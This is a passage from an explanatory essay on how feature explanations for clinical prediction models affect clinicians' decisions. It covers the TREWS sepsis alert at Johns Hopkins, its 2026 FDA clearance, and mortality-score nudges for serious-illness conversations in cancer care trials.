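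A clinician can still do better than these counts by adding information the model lacks, as Mrs Hale's nurse can once the list draws her attention to the antibiotic. In Christine's case, the problem lay outside what the tool was built to assess, so the bar chart could not show it. The participants had to notice for themselves that the most important fact about her was missing.

### Who might gain, and from what

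Supporters of explanations can reply that less experienced clinicians benefit more from them. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, people who rated their own knowledge of these patients lower found the tool more helpful. About half of all participants said the tool helped them more in uncertain cases once it included explanations, but the overall change narrowly missed statistical significance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* also cites a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations improved accuracy among participants who were not experts in the task, but not among experts.

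Less experienced clinicians may be easier to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. In Panigutti and colleagues' experiment, the unexplained suggestion had a stronger influence on people who were less familiar with estimating heart attack risk. In Pavia, the more experienced doctors agreed with the model more often, although ten doctors are too few to establish a trend. The London juniors stopped unsafe advice about as often as the seniors did (79% of the time compared with 83%), but they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Being able to call a colleague may protect juniors more than the list of feature attributions does.

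Teaching clinicians to read SHAP charts, which they often misread, does not teach them when the model fails. The Pavia doctors had watched a video on the prediction task and how to interpret each explanation, and they still accepted most of the wrong predictions. Festor and colleagues recommend that training cover the tool's intended patients and its limitations. They suggest that even a short briefing might have helped two junior doctors, whom the experimenter playing the nurse persuaded to let an unsafe dose go ahead. Stronger training would let clinicians practise on past alerts and tell them after each one whether the prediction was right, so that they could learn which feature lists tend to accompany false alarms. A hospital could test this by training half of the clinicians that way before the main experiment.

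A different display might also help, though the most popular one may not be the safest. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the decision tree, which took longer to read than the SHAP chart, may encourage more critical reasoning. Their study could not test this, because doctors saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed. Panigutti and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an explanation takes effort to evaluate, a system may have to force users to think analytically. For a sepsis alert, that could mean asking the nurse what she thinks before showing the list, which would add time to every alert.

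Clinicians often ask for a measure of the model's uncertainty. In Wysocki and colleagues' survey, 22 of the 23 participants wanted one. It would help if the model were less certain when it was wrong. But a tool that doesn't account for the complications of chemotherapy could be wrong about Christine and still report high certainty, because her COVID-19 really was mild.

A plain statement of what the model leaves out, such as "This score does not detect emergencies caused by cancer treatment," might have helped her more. Mrs Hale's hospital could test its own note about the missing reason for the antibiotic by adding a group of decisions in which clinicians see the note instead of the factor list, then counting how many wrong predictions clinicians reject in each group.

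## What happened when a factor list went live at Johns Hopkins

Most of the experiments so far gave prepared cases to clinicians who knew they were in a study. The evidence on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert, comes from ordinary clinical work. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore developed TREWS, and the university's health system introduced it in stages at five hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) analysed two years of logged responses to the alert in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, also led by Henry, reports interviews with staff at one of the five hospitals.

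### From model to patient list

TREWS uses laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, past procedures, medical history and every medication except antibiotics. Leaving out antibiotics removes the most obvious treatment-confounded factor, but the model can still infer a doctor's suspicion from a note that mentions a possible infection. The developers used the same model at every hospital but set each hospital's threshold to the level that would have caught 80% of its past sepsis cases.

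At the hospital in the interview study, TREWS waited to send an alert until a patient with a high enough risk score also had a sign of organ dysfunction in the record, because clinicians had asked for alerts they could verify. This gave them somewhat less warning, although clinicians in the case-summary study had wanted to start antibiotics hours before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis.

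The alert was an icon in the patient list, and clinicians could ignore it and still use the rest of the record. Clicking it opened a page with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the factors behind the alert, and the status of treatments such as antibiotics. A physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) could confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. Nurses could screen the alert first and pass it on if they saw signs of a new infection or confusion.

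### Stars without numbers

The page listed the measurements in the model with the patient's values and starred the most important measurements. The software chose which to star by mean replacement, the one-value-at-a-time method described earlier. The page did not show clinicians how much each replacement changed the prediction or how the starred measurements ranked.

Stars hide the method's double counting, but they also hide whether a value raised or lowered the risk and how much more it mattered than the next one down. The full list of values still gave clinicians more context than three factors would have.

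Here, Mrs Hale's antibiotic would not add to her score, and it would not appear on the page and make her nurse doubt the score. If her lactate and breathing rate still took the score past the threshold, and the hospital counted a raised lactate as a sign of organ dysfunction, the delay would not prevent a false alert.

### What clinicians did with 31,591 alerts

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and produced alerts for 31,591 of them. That is about 13 alerts per hospital per day, based on Henry and colleagues' start dates for each hospital. TREWS flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 visits that met retrospective criteria for sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%.

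Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, although they did not have to. They evaluated 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Earlier systems typically had reported response rates of 6% to 45%, or needed dedicated staff to handle the alerts.

The published counts also show how well clinicians separated true alerts from false ones. Each figure in the "No sepsis" column is the total minus the sepsis cases.

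| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Evaluated by a clinician | 7,603 | 20,640 | 28,243 |
| Confirmed as sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Share of evaluated alerts confirmed | 71% | 25% | 38% |

About a quarter of all alerts were right (8,033 of 31,591). Of the alerts that a clinician confirmed, about half were right, compared with 13% of those that a clinician evaluated but did not confirm. The clinicians' judgments therefore added a good deal of information to the model's output. But clinicians could also examine the patient, so the counts can't show whether the stars contributed anything.

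The gap between 71% and 25% may also make the clinicians' judgment look more accurate than it was. As at Michigan, the retrospective criteria rely partly on clinicians' orders, so when a doctor confirms an alert and orders cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case.

The 5,256 confirmed alerts for patients without sepsis by these criteria could point to over-reliance. Some of these patients may have had an infection without meeting the full definition, and doctors have good reason to be cautious when they suspect sepsis. Others may have received antibiotics and fluids they did not need. Henry and colleagues name over-prescription as a possible harm but say they could not measure it.

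They also describe the system's precision as high, because clinicians confirmed more than one in three evaluated alerts, and contrast this with 2.4% for a widely used competitor. But the first figure is how often clinicians agreed with an alert, while the second is how often sepsis followed a competitor's alert within 24 hours. A fairer figure for TREWS is the 25% from its own alert counts. That is still higher than the 14.5% for version 2 of the Epic model in Boston, though the definitions of sepsis differ there too.

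### Why so many responded

The alert's design probably helped. TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient had at least two general signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test each time someone opened the chart. All 20 people in the interview study preferred TREWS.

The rollout was also unusually thorough. Before launch, a team that included local clinicians explained the alert to staff and recruited supporters in each hospital. TREWS ran in the background while the technical team counted its alerts, and then a pilot group used it. After launch, the technical and clinical teams tracked each unit's responses through weekly summaries.

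*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped shape it from the start. It contrasts TREWS with the Epic sepsis model, where staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, but notes that the two systems differ in too many ways for one cause to explain the gap. A hospital that copied the starred list without the training, quiet icon and local thresholds should not expect to match TREWS's 89%.

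Clinicians' responses to an alert depended more on who received it than on the patient's condition. Among sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to enter an evaluation within three hours. Clinicians who had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days were also 22% more likely to do so. Clinicians responded less often when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, which is consistent with research on alert fatigue.

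### Earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths

Henry and colleagues then looked at 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. When a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter than when nobody did. When a clinician confirmed sepsis within three hours, the median was 1.85 hours shorter than when the alert was dismissed or still unanswered. These estimates adjust for the patient's condition, the time of day and the clinician's experience with the system.

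Part of the 1.85 hours is close to inevitable. Doctors who confirm sepsis have decided that the patient needs treatment, so they would order antibiotics sooner than doctors who have decided against it, at least for now, and dismissed the alert. This would happen even if the alert changed no one's opinion. Some doctors may have decided on antibiotics before opening the page and confirmed the alert as part of the paperwork.

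The companion study of deaths used a similar design and covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before antibiotic treatment. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when one did not. For example, if 16 in every 100 patients in the slower group died, about 13 in every 100 in the faster group would have died.

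Freethink points out that a slow response can come from a small or overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse with or without an alert. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with severe acute illness, who are more likely to die, so the comparison group may have started out sicker. The opposite bias is possible too, because staff may respond fastest to patients who look close to collapse. The researchers adjusted for severity, and Roy Adams, a co-author, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to account for as many factors as possible. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, and nurses on a short-staffed ward rarely record that they are short of time.

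Later accounts have dropped this caution. 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System Hospital Sepsis Detection* reports, citing a Johns Hopkins release, that the system has reduced hospital deaths by nearly 20%. The commentary that praised the developers' work with clinicians calls the outcome study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to receive alerts or go without them.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies reported clinical outcomes. One was the TREWS study, and another was a randomized trial of a different alert at a single centre in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is better evidence than the TREWS study that a sepsis alert can speed up treatment,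 but it doesn't show what TREWS achieved or what a factor list adds. Its claim, a difference of about 8 percentage points, is also more modest than the fall of nearly a fifth in deaths reported for TREWS.

### What the users said

The interviews took place between October 2018 and April 2019 at a 285-bed community hospital. The 13 physicians and seven nurses worked in the emergency department, in intensive care or on general wards, and had used TREWS for at least six months. Unlike most clinicians in the earlier interview studies, they were describing a factor display they had used with real patients.

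The Johns Hopkins clinicians did not see understanding the model's calculation as a main reason to use it. None fully understood the machine learning, and some were curious about it, but they did not think that knowing the logic behind an individual alert would change their decision. They also had little time to explore the importance display while treating patients. The Toronto clinicians, by contrast, repeatedly asked to see the variables behind a score. People may want an explanation most before they have seen a system work, and this may partly explain the difference. The Toronto group was imagining a strange new alarm, whereas the Johns Hopkins group already had experience of when TREWS was right.

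Some users wrongly assumed that TREWS, like the old alert, checked whether values had passed fixed limits. The starred list may have encouraged this mistake, since a star beside a lactate of 2.6 looks much like a laboratory's mark for an abnormal result. A clinician who makes this mistake might dismiss an alert because no single value is past its limit, though the model may have responded to a combination of values that are each unremarkable.

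Clinicians' trust in the system came mostly from outside the alert page. They watched how TREWS behaved with different patients, and many used it because a colleague or department head had endorsed it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. Users also valued being able to question the developers about design choices and adjust the alert to their own unit.

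This kind of trust helps a clinician decide whether to take TREWS seriously in general. It is less useful for recognising that a particular alert is wrong, because a system with a good track record still makes mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the clinicians relied on seeing the patient at the bedside, where they could notice cues that never reached the health record. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Waiting for organ dysfunction supported this habit, because by then there was usually something to find.

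Several users worried about over-reliance. One had seen colleagues "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and stop assessing patients. Others feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed.

All 20 participants worked at one hospital, had used TREWS for months and agreed to talk about it, so the sample underrepresented people who had given up on the alert.

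### The 712 dismissals

Henry and colleagues also studied alerts that clinicians dismissed for patients who turned out to have sepsis. They included only patients who received at least four consecutive days of antibiotics, or antibiotics until they died, entered hospice or moved to another hospital, because these patients were more likely to have had a real infection. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 alerts for this group within three hours, confirming 1,751 and dismissing 712 (29%).

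The researchers counted a patient as missing the key signs of sepsis if no more than one of these three was present before the alert:

- lactate above 2.0 mmol/L
- a white blood cell count above 12 or below 4 (thousand per microlitre)
- a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C

The table compares what went with a prompt evaluation and what went with dismissing a true alert, after adjustment for the other factors.

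| Circumstance | Evaluated within 3 hours | True alert dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Key signs missing | No clear difference | More often |
| Severe acute illness | No clear difference | More often |
| Older patient | More often | Less often |
| Emergency department clinician | More often | Less often |
| Clinician had evaluated another alert recently | More often | Less often |
| Evening or night shift | No clear difference | More often |

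Clinicians were as willing to open an alert for a patient without the usual signs of sepsis as for one with them, but they made different decisions afterwards. Most likely, they compared the alert with their own idea of sepsis and dismissed it when the two did not match. The factor display would have made this comparison easy because it put the values on the same page as the buttons.

Checking for familiar signs is often sensible. Most alerts that clinicians evaluated but did not confirm were for patients without sepsis, and a patient with a normal lactate, white count and temperature is less likely to have it. But a doctor doesn't need a model to suspect sepsis in a feverish patient with a high lactate. The alert is most useful when the signs are unusual or have not yet appeared, and clinicians were more likely to reject those alerts.

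Mrs Hale's case shows how the habit can lead clinicians to believe a false alert or dismiss a true one. Her lactate is above the limit and her temperature, at 37.9 °C, is just below it, so her white cell count determines whether she has two of the three signs. An operation can raise the count without infection. If hers is 13, she has two signs, and her nurse may find a false alert convincing. If the count is normal and she is developing sepsis, she belongs to the group whose true alerts clinicians dismissed more often.

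The page asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so dismissing an alert could have been correct for someone who became septic hours later. To explain the night-time pattern, Henry and colleagues suggest that staff with many patients may have thought dismissing an alert was quicker than confirming it and completing the page.

The 29% could also understate the problem, because the analysis included only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. If a clinician dismissed an alert and the team did not recognise the infection for two days, that patient was not counted.

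The researchers recommend teaching staff about unusual presentations of sepsis and providing extra support at busy times. In interviews, clinicians said trial evidence would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, as would seeing firsthand a patient whose alert they had dismissed and who later proved to have sepsis. Based on these answers, a hospital could take a more specific step and send each clinician the outcomes of the alerts they dismissed. These reports should include correct dismissals, because a clinician who hears only about mistakes may start confirming every alert.

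### The comparison nobody made

Every clinician who opened the TREWS page could see the starred values, so the study has no group that used the same alert without them. The stars may have helped clinicians reject some false alerts, persuaded them to accept others, or made no difference. The interviews suggest the stars may have made no difference to many users, who had little time for the display, but people do not always notice what influences them.

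The system already recorded everything needed to test whether the stars affected clinicians' evaluations. The hospitals could have hidden the stars for a random half of the patients, left the values in place, and compared the shares of true and false alerts that clinicians confirmed. With 7,603 evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis and 20,640 for patients without it, the test could have detected changes of about 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively. These estimates would be somewhat less precise because the same clinicians evaluated many alerts, but the test would still have been far larger than any of the laboratory experiments with clinicians.

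All five hospitals belonged to one health system, and several of the people who studied TREWS could profit from it. Suchi Saria, a senior author of both papers, founded and holds equity in Bayesian Health, which sells the technology. The university also holds equity, and it shares in the revenue with Saria and Henry under a licence agreement. The researchers disclosed these interests, which don't make their counts wrong but are a reason for another group to repeat the study, especially to check the outcome results.

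### Clearance in 2026

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (FDA, 2026) shows that the agency cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on April 30, 2026, nearly 14 months after receiving the application. Medical Device Network describes the device as part of the TREWS platform. Bayesian Health (2026) calls it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian device updates its prediction for any adult in an acute hospital.

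The cleared version uses 115 inputs, including medications and requests for specialist consultations. It is unclear from the published summary whether the device still excludes antibiotics. Even if it does, a consultation request reflects a clinician's concern, so a hospital considering the device should ask how well it performs on predictions made before any clinician has acted.

The company tested it on 7,732 visits at four hospitals. Software first set aside visits with no sign of infection and related organ dysfunction, and physicians reviewed the remaining possible sepsis cases.

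| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
| Visits without sepsis that had no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) |

The company's target was for the lower end of the uncertainty range to be above 80% on each of the first two measures. The device missed this target because the lower end for sepsis cases was 74.2%. FDA cleared it based on its overall performance, taking into account that only about 3% of these visits involved sepsis. The software raised between seven and eight wrong flags for each correct one, partly because it could flag the same patient repeatedly.

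In CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, company officials say the device detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The 79.4% figure does not show this, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset. Earlier warnings would also bring back the problem that the Johns Hopkins developers solved by waiting. If the patient has no visible signs yet, clinicians cannot check the alert at the bedside.

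The cleared device still shows a summary of factors that may have contributed to each flag. The company tested whether users could understand the device and carry out its critical tasks. The published summary reports that it passed, but gives no results on whether the factors help anyone reject a wrong flag. The device has not been validated in patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, but Mrs Hale, a day after her operation, would be eligible for monitoring.

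Bayesian Health was also seeking an additional Medicare payment, starting in October 2026, for hospitals that use the system, and expected a decision in early August. More hospitals may adopt it if Medicare pays. The company's plan for monitoring the device after launch covers how accurate the flags are. A hospital could also track how its clinicians respond to true and false flags, and hide the factor summary for some patients at random to learn whether the summary makes a difference.

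## Explaining mortality predictions that prompt serious-illness conversations

Some hospitals and cancer clinics score how likely a patient is to die within the next six or twelve months. A clinician who receives a sepsis alert looks for something to treat, but the usual response to a high mortality score is a serious-illness conversation, in which the clinician explores what the patient understands about the illness, what matters most to them and what they want from treatment. The clinician may also refer the patient to palliative care, which concentrates on symptoms and quality of life and can run alongside treatment of the disease. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that mortality prediction is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care.

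The main reason for building these scores is that doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live. *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data* cites evidence that oncology clinicians overestimate life expectancy for up to 70% of their patients.

A factor list for this purpose has to support a judgement about prognosis, so it should include "age 81" even though nobody can change a patient's age. A wrong prediction is also harder to define. If a model gives 100 patients a 35% risk of death and 35 of them die, the model was right about the group, and none of the 65 survivors is an error. A clinician looking at one patient can at most spot a fault in the basis for the score, such as a cancer code left over from a scan that ruled cancer out.

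### Deleting codes from the record at Stanford

*Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that Stanford piloted to find newly admitted patients for its palliative care team. Records do not show who would benefit from palliative care, so the developers predicted death within 3 to 12 months instead. Less than three months leaves too little time to arrange care, and predictions beyond a year are unreliable. The inputs were mainly counts of diagnosis, procedure, prescription and visit codes over the previous year. The model had 13,654 inputs, of which an average of 74 per patient were nonzero.

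To explain one patient's score, the software uses a variant of mean replacement that deletes every occurrence of a code from the record, instead of substituting an average, and measures how far the probability falls. It sets age to zero and switches the recorded sex. The clinician sees up to five codes in each category, ranked by the size of the fall.

Avati and colleagues published the lists for two patients with high scores. The table shows the five largest falls for each.

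| Patient who died within the period (score 0.946) | Fall | Patient who lived longer than a year (score 0.909) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of bladder cancer | 0.0051 | Number of scan visits (19) | 0.2239 |
| History of prostate cancer | 0.0019 | Cancer spread to the liver | 0.1299 |
| Pathology consultation during surgery | 0.0017 | Rectal cancer | 0.1254 |
| Radiology procedure using a catheter | 0.0014 | Darbepoetin, a drug for anaemia | 0.0619 |
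| Spine scans | 0.0013 | X-ray of the leg | 0.0502 |

For the first patient, the 15 listed drops in the score add up to less than 0.02, although the score was 0.946. As with mean replacement, a code gets little credit when other codes carry similar information. The patient was 81, but age appears to contribute only 0.001, and the software calculated that figure by treating the patient as a newborn with a history of bladder cancer. A reader could learn which codes ranked first, but not why the score was high.

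The second list, for the patient who survived, is easier to believe. Nothing in it would have led a clinician to doubt the score, because rectal cancer that has spread to the liver is a good reason to expect death. The largest factor, the number of scans, reflects care doctors had already chosen to give. An allergy tablet, lower on the list, ranked above the patient's fever and low platelet count.

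Even so, referring the second patient might have been right. The palliative care team reviewed the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients from the highest-scoring group and judged all 50 suitable for referral on the prediction date, including those who lived more than a year. The paper describes no review of lower-scoring patients for comparison, so we can't tell how strict the reviewers were. But the review suggests that a false alarm does less harm here than in sepsis, where it can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

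### The Pennsylvania trials

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a University of Pennsylvania trial of mortality predictions in nine cancer clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic began with usual care and a randomly chosen batch switched to the new system every four weeks until all had it.

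Each Thursday, a clinician in the new system received an email comparing their number of serious-illness conversations with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk of dying within 180days, provided the risk was at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out.

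The published description of the list mentions patient identifiers, the author and date of any earlier conversation, and a box for opting out of the reminder, but no factors or percentage. Clinicians apparently learned only that a patient might benefit from a conversation.

In visits by high-risk patients, clinicians documented serious-illness conversations about four times as often under the new system, in 15.2% of visits compared with 3.6% under usual care. The rate also rose by about two percentage points among patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had become used to thinking about prognosis. The system therefore had a large effect without a factor list, though a list might have increased the effect.

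The trial introduced the prediction together with several other measures, so it can't separate their effects. For about a year before the trial, clinicians had already received weekly emails showing their own conversation rates and an anonymous comparison with colleagues, and they continued to receive them during the usual-care period. The increase in conversations is therefore probably due more to the patient list and the text messages than to the comparison. Manz and colleagues suspect that the default reminders mattered most.

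*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks. The rate of serious-illness conversations for high-risk patients rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 0.70, but the published adjusted ratio is 0.25, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. Among high-risk patients alone, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. Intensive care use, hospice use and deaths in hospital did not clearly change.

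By the end of follow-up, 35% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. The model separated the groups well, but nearly two-thirds of the patients it classified as high-risk were still alive.

The cancer centre kept the text reminders, and *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested two additions to them in 4,450 high-risk patients. Some clinicians also received comparisons with their peers, and some patients received a three-question survey meant to prepare them for the conversation. Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a documented conversation with the reminders alone, 11.5% with either addition alone and 14.1% with both. The gain from combining them was barely statistically significant.

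### A trial and an experiment from 2025

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler score in 15 community clinics in Tennessee. For patients with advanced lung or digestive-tract cancer, the software added up weighted risk factors from national palliative care guidelines. In seven of the clinics, the oncologist received a message giving the reasons for a palliative care referral. Unless the oncologist opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason, a nurse telephoned the patient to offer a visit.

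In those clinics, 43.9% of patients completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% elsewhere. Oncologists opted out for 31 of 296 patients, most often because they thought the patient's symptoms were too mild. Patients did not report better quality of life, but by 24 weeks fewer than half of those surveyed in one group, and about half in the other, were still responding.

The trial can't show whether the explanation mattered, because it came with the automatic referral. Before each message, research staff compared the score with the patient's chart and removed patients for whom the software had recorded a risk factor that was not there. They could catch these errors because the score had a short list of criteria, each of which they could check against the chart. An oncologist between appointments would have less time, and nobody could check 13,654 inputs this way.

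*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 51 oncologists. Each read three invented lung cancer cases. For each case, they estimated how long the patient would live and then saw a one-sentence prediction from an unexplained algorithm. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a reference value based on a published index.

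| What the oncologist saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| Case only | 54.9% |
| Prognosis compared with the oncologist's other patients | 56.8% |
| Life expectancy in months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The predictions were always right, because the researchers derived them from the reference value. The oncologists moved towards these accurate predictions without any explanation, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have resisted wrong ones. They hardly changed their decisions. They had recommended palliative care in 70% of cases before seeing the prediction, and they changed fewer than 1% of those recommendations afterwards. Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise explanations, but they did not test any.

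### What clinicians wanted explained

A separate team including Parikh and Manz interviewed 29 oncology clinicians at Pennsylvania. Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute, summarises the results in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* The clinicians saw the score mainly as a prompt to have a conversation they had been putting off. They said they know which variables matter most in a simple risk score but can't see much of this in a machine learning model. Some feared that colleagues would trust the model over their own judgement, and one thought it could make them "less present or available to my patients".

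*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 oncologists, nurses and social workers in New York before the launch of a score that predicts death within six months. They wanted to know how accurate the tool was, what data it used, how it was developed, and how it would keep up with new cancer treatments. A list of the factors behind one patient's score would only partly answer the question about data and would not answer the others.

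Only one of these interview studies showed participants a list of factors. In *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models*, Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues (2023) showed ten oncologists, 15 patients with metastatic cancer and five relatives a report about another patient, with a predicted survival curve and the variables that had influenced it. The oncologists had concerns about explainability even when they could see these variables.

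Some evidence supports the concern that clinicians will rely too much on algorithms. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), clinicians gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a clinician in another profession.

### Telling patients

The Pennsylvania clinicians worried that patients would find the prediction in their online record, with nobody there to explain it. Several New York clinicians feared that a number would take away hope. One oncologist said, "I don't want to disturb the peace," referring to the calm that some patients reach near death.

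Other clinicians in the New York study wanted to give patients a time frame. A social worker said that many of her Chinese immigrant patients ask how long they have because they want to prepare their funerals properly. Patients themselves mostly say they want to be told. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 88% of the patients who answered the survey wanted to know "all the details". But about half did not answer, and people who avoid the subject were probably less likely to reply.

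The patients Hildebrand and colleagues interviewed generally said they would trust the model's results completely if their doctor presented them. They also wanted to know whether their doctors were using such a model, and some reacted badly to seeing a median survival time. Because patients may trust the results completely, the doctor is responsible for filtering the list of features behind a prediction. A patient who hears "fourteen scans" as a reason for a poor prognosis may conclude that the scans did harm.

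### What the lists contain, and what they return to the team

Most mortality models use structured data, so their explanations list age, diagnoses, blood results, drugs and recent admissions. These inputs contain little information about symptoms or how well the patient functions, which oncologists consider when they judge prognosis and clinicians can often observe as the patient walks into the room. Adding patients' own reports of symptoms and function to one cancer model raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 in hospital-based oncology, according to *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data*.

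Some newer models also read clinical notes. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, trained one network on intensive care patients' vital signs and another on their notes from the first 48 hours. A logistic regression then adds the two results on the log-odds scale, which shows exactly how much the notes and the vital signs each contributed to the sum. Integrated Gradients identifies the most influential words in the notes. The paper suggests earlier goals-of-care discussions as one use.

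A word list of this kind can reflect the team's own opinion back to them. Suppose an oncologist believes that a patient has a 45% chance of dying within six months and writes "poor prognosis" in the notes. The model uses the note, predicts a 45% risk and highlights the phrase, but would have predicted 20% without the note. The oncologist may feel that the model has confirmed her view, although the evidence from other sources pointed to a lower risk.

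For somebody else, the same phrase could be the most useful item on the list. A nurse practitioner in New York described a vascular surgeon who wanted to amputate the limb of a patient with a very limited prognosis from cancer. The surgeon would have benefited from knowing what the oncologist thought. Software can serve both readers by showing the phrase as a dated quotation with its author's name and by giving the score with and without the notes.

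### One list, item by item

Mr Danek is a hypothetical 74-year-old with lung cancer. The model gives him a 38% risk of dying within 180 days, compared with an average of 8% at his clinic.

| Factor | Points | Use to the clinician | Use with Mr Danek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread to the liver | +9 | Strong reason for concern | Can discuss it if he already knows |
| Albumin 2.6 g/dL, down from 3.5 three months ago | +6 | Suggests worsening illness or poor nutrition | Better to ask about appetite and weight |
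| Two emergency admissions in 60 days | +5 | Worth checking the reasons | A natural way to begin |
| "Poor prognosis" in a note | +4 | The oncologist's own opinion | Do not repeat |
| Age 74 | +3 | Already obvious | Do not give as a reason |
| Fourteen scans in the past year | +2 | Reflects care already given | Do not repeat |
| Two missed appointments | +1 | Worth asking why | Do not repeat, as it sounds like blame |
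| **Total** | **+30** | | |

The admissions are the most helpful item for the conversation. His oncologist could say that he has been in hospital twice since the summer and ask what those weeks were like for him. This question is about something he lived through, and the oncologist can ask it without mentioning a model.

Checking the admissions could also expose a weakness in the score. If one was for a wrist he broke on an icy step, it may have raised his score too much, although a fall can also be a sign of frailty. The list would not show that he started a new drug last month, one that did not exist when the developers trained the model. His oncologist would have to remember the drug, which might matter more than anything in the table.

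Albumin, a blood protein that falls in serious illness, could also mislead, because raising it with an infusion would probably do nothing for his prognosis. The list does not show that he now spends most of the day in a chair, which is a good reason to have the conversation soon.

### Whether to show the factors, or the number

The first argument for leaving out the factors is that conversations in Pennsylvania increased about fourfold without them. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a systematic review of prompts to clinicians, lists limited communication training, fear of distressing patients and competing demands among the reasons clinicians don't start these discussions. A factor list removes none of these obstacles, and it may give an optimistic doctor grounds to dispute the prediction. Mr Danek's oncologist could attribute the prediction to the broken wrist and cancel the reminder,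 though Mr Danek's risk would still be far above average without the fracture.

There are separate reasons to withhold the number. In Pennsylvania, "high-risk" meant a risk of at least 10%, so a patient at 12% was listed but would most likely be alive six months later. Someone who read "high risk of death" in an online record would probably imagine much worse. A clinician who knows the risk is 90% might also withhold treatment too soon, which can help make the prediction come true. However, in the 2025 experiment, giving life expectancy in months corrected the oncologists' estimates, while ranking the patient against others did not.

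The argument for showing factors is that clinicians can't find errors in a flag without them. The Tennessee staff found wrong scores only because they could check each criterion. A doctor may also need a reason to give a patient who asks why the subject has come up today.

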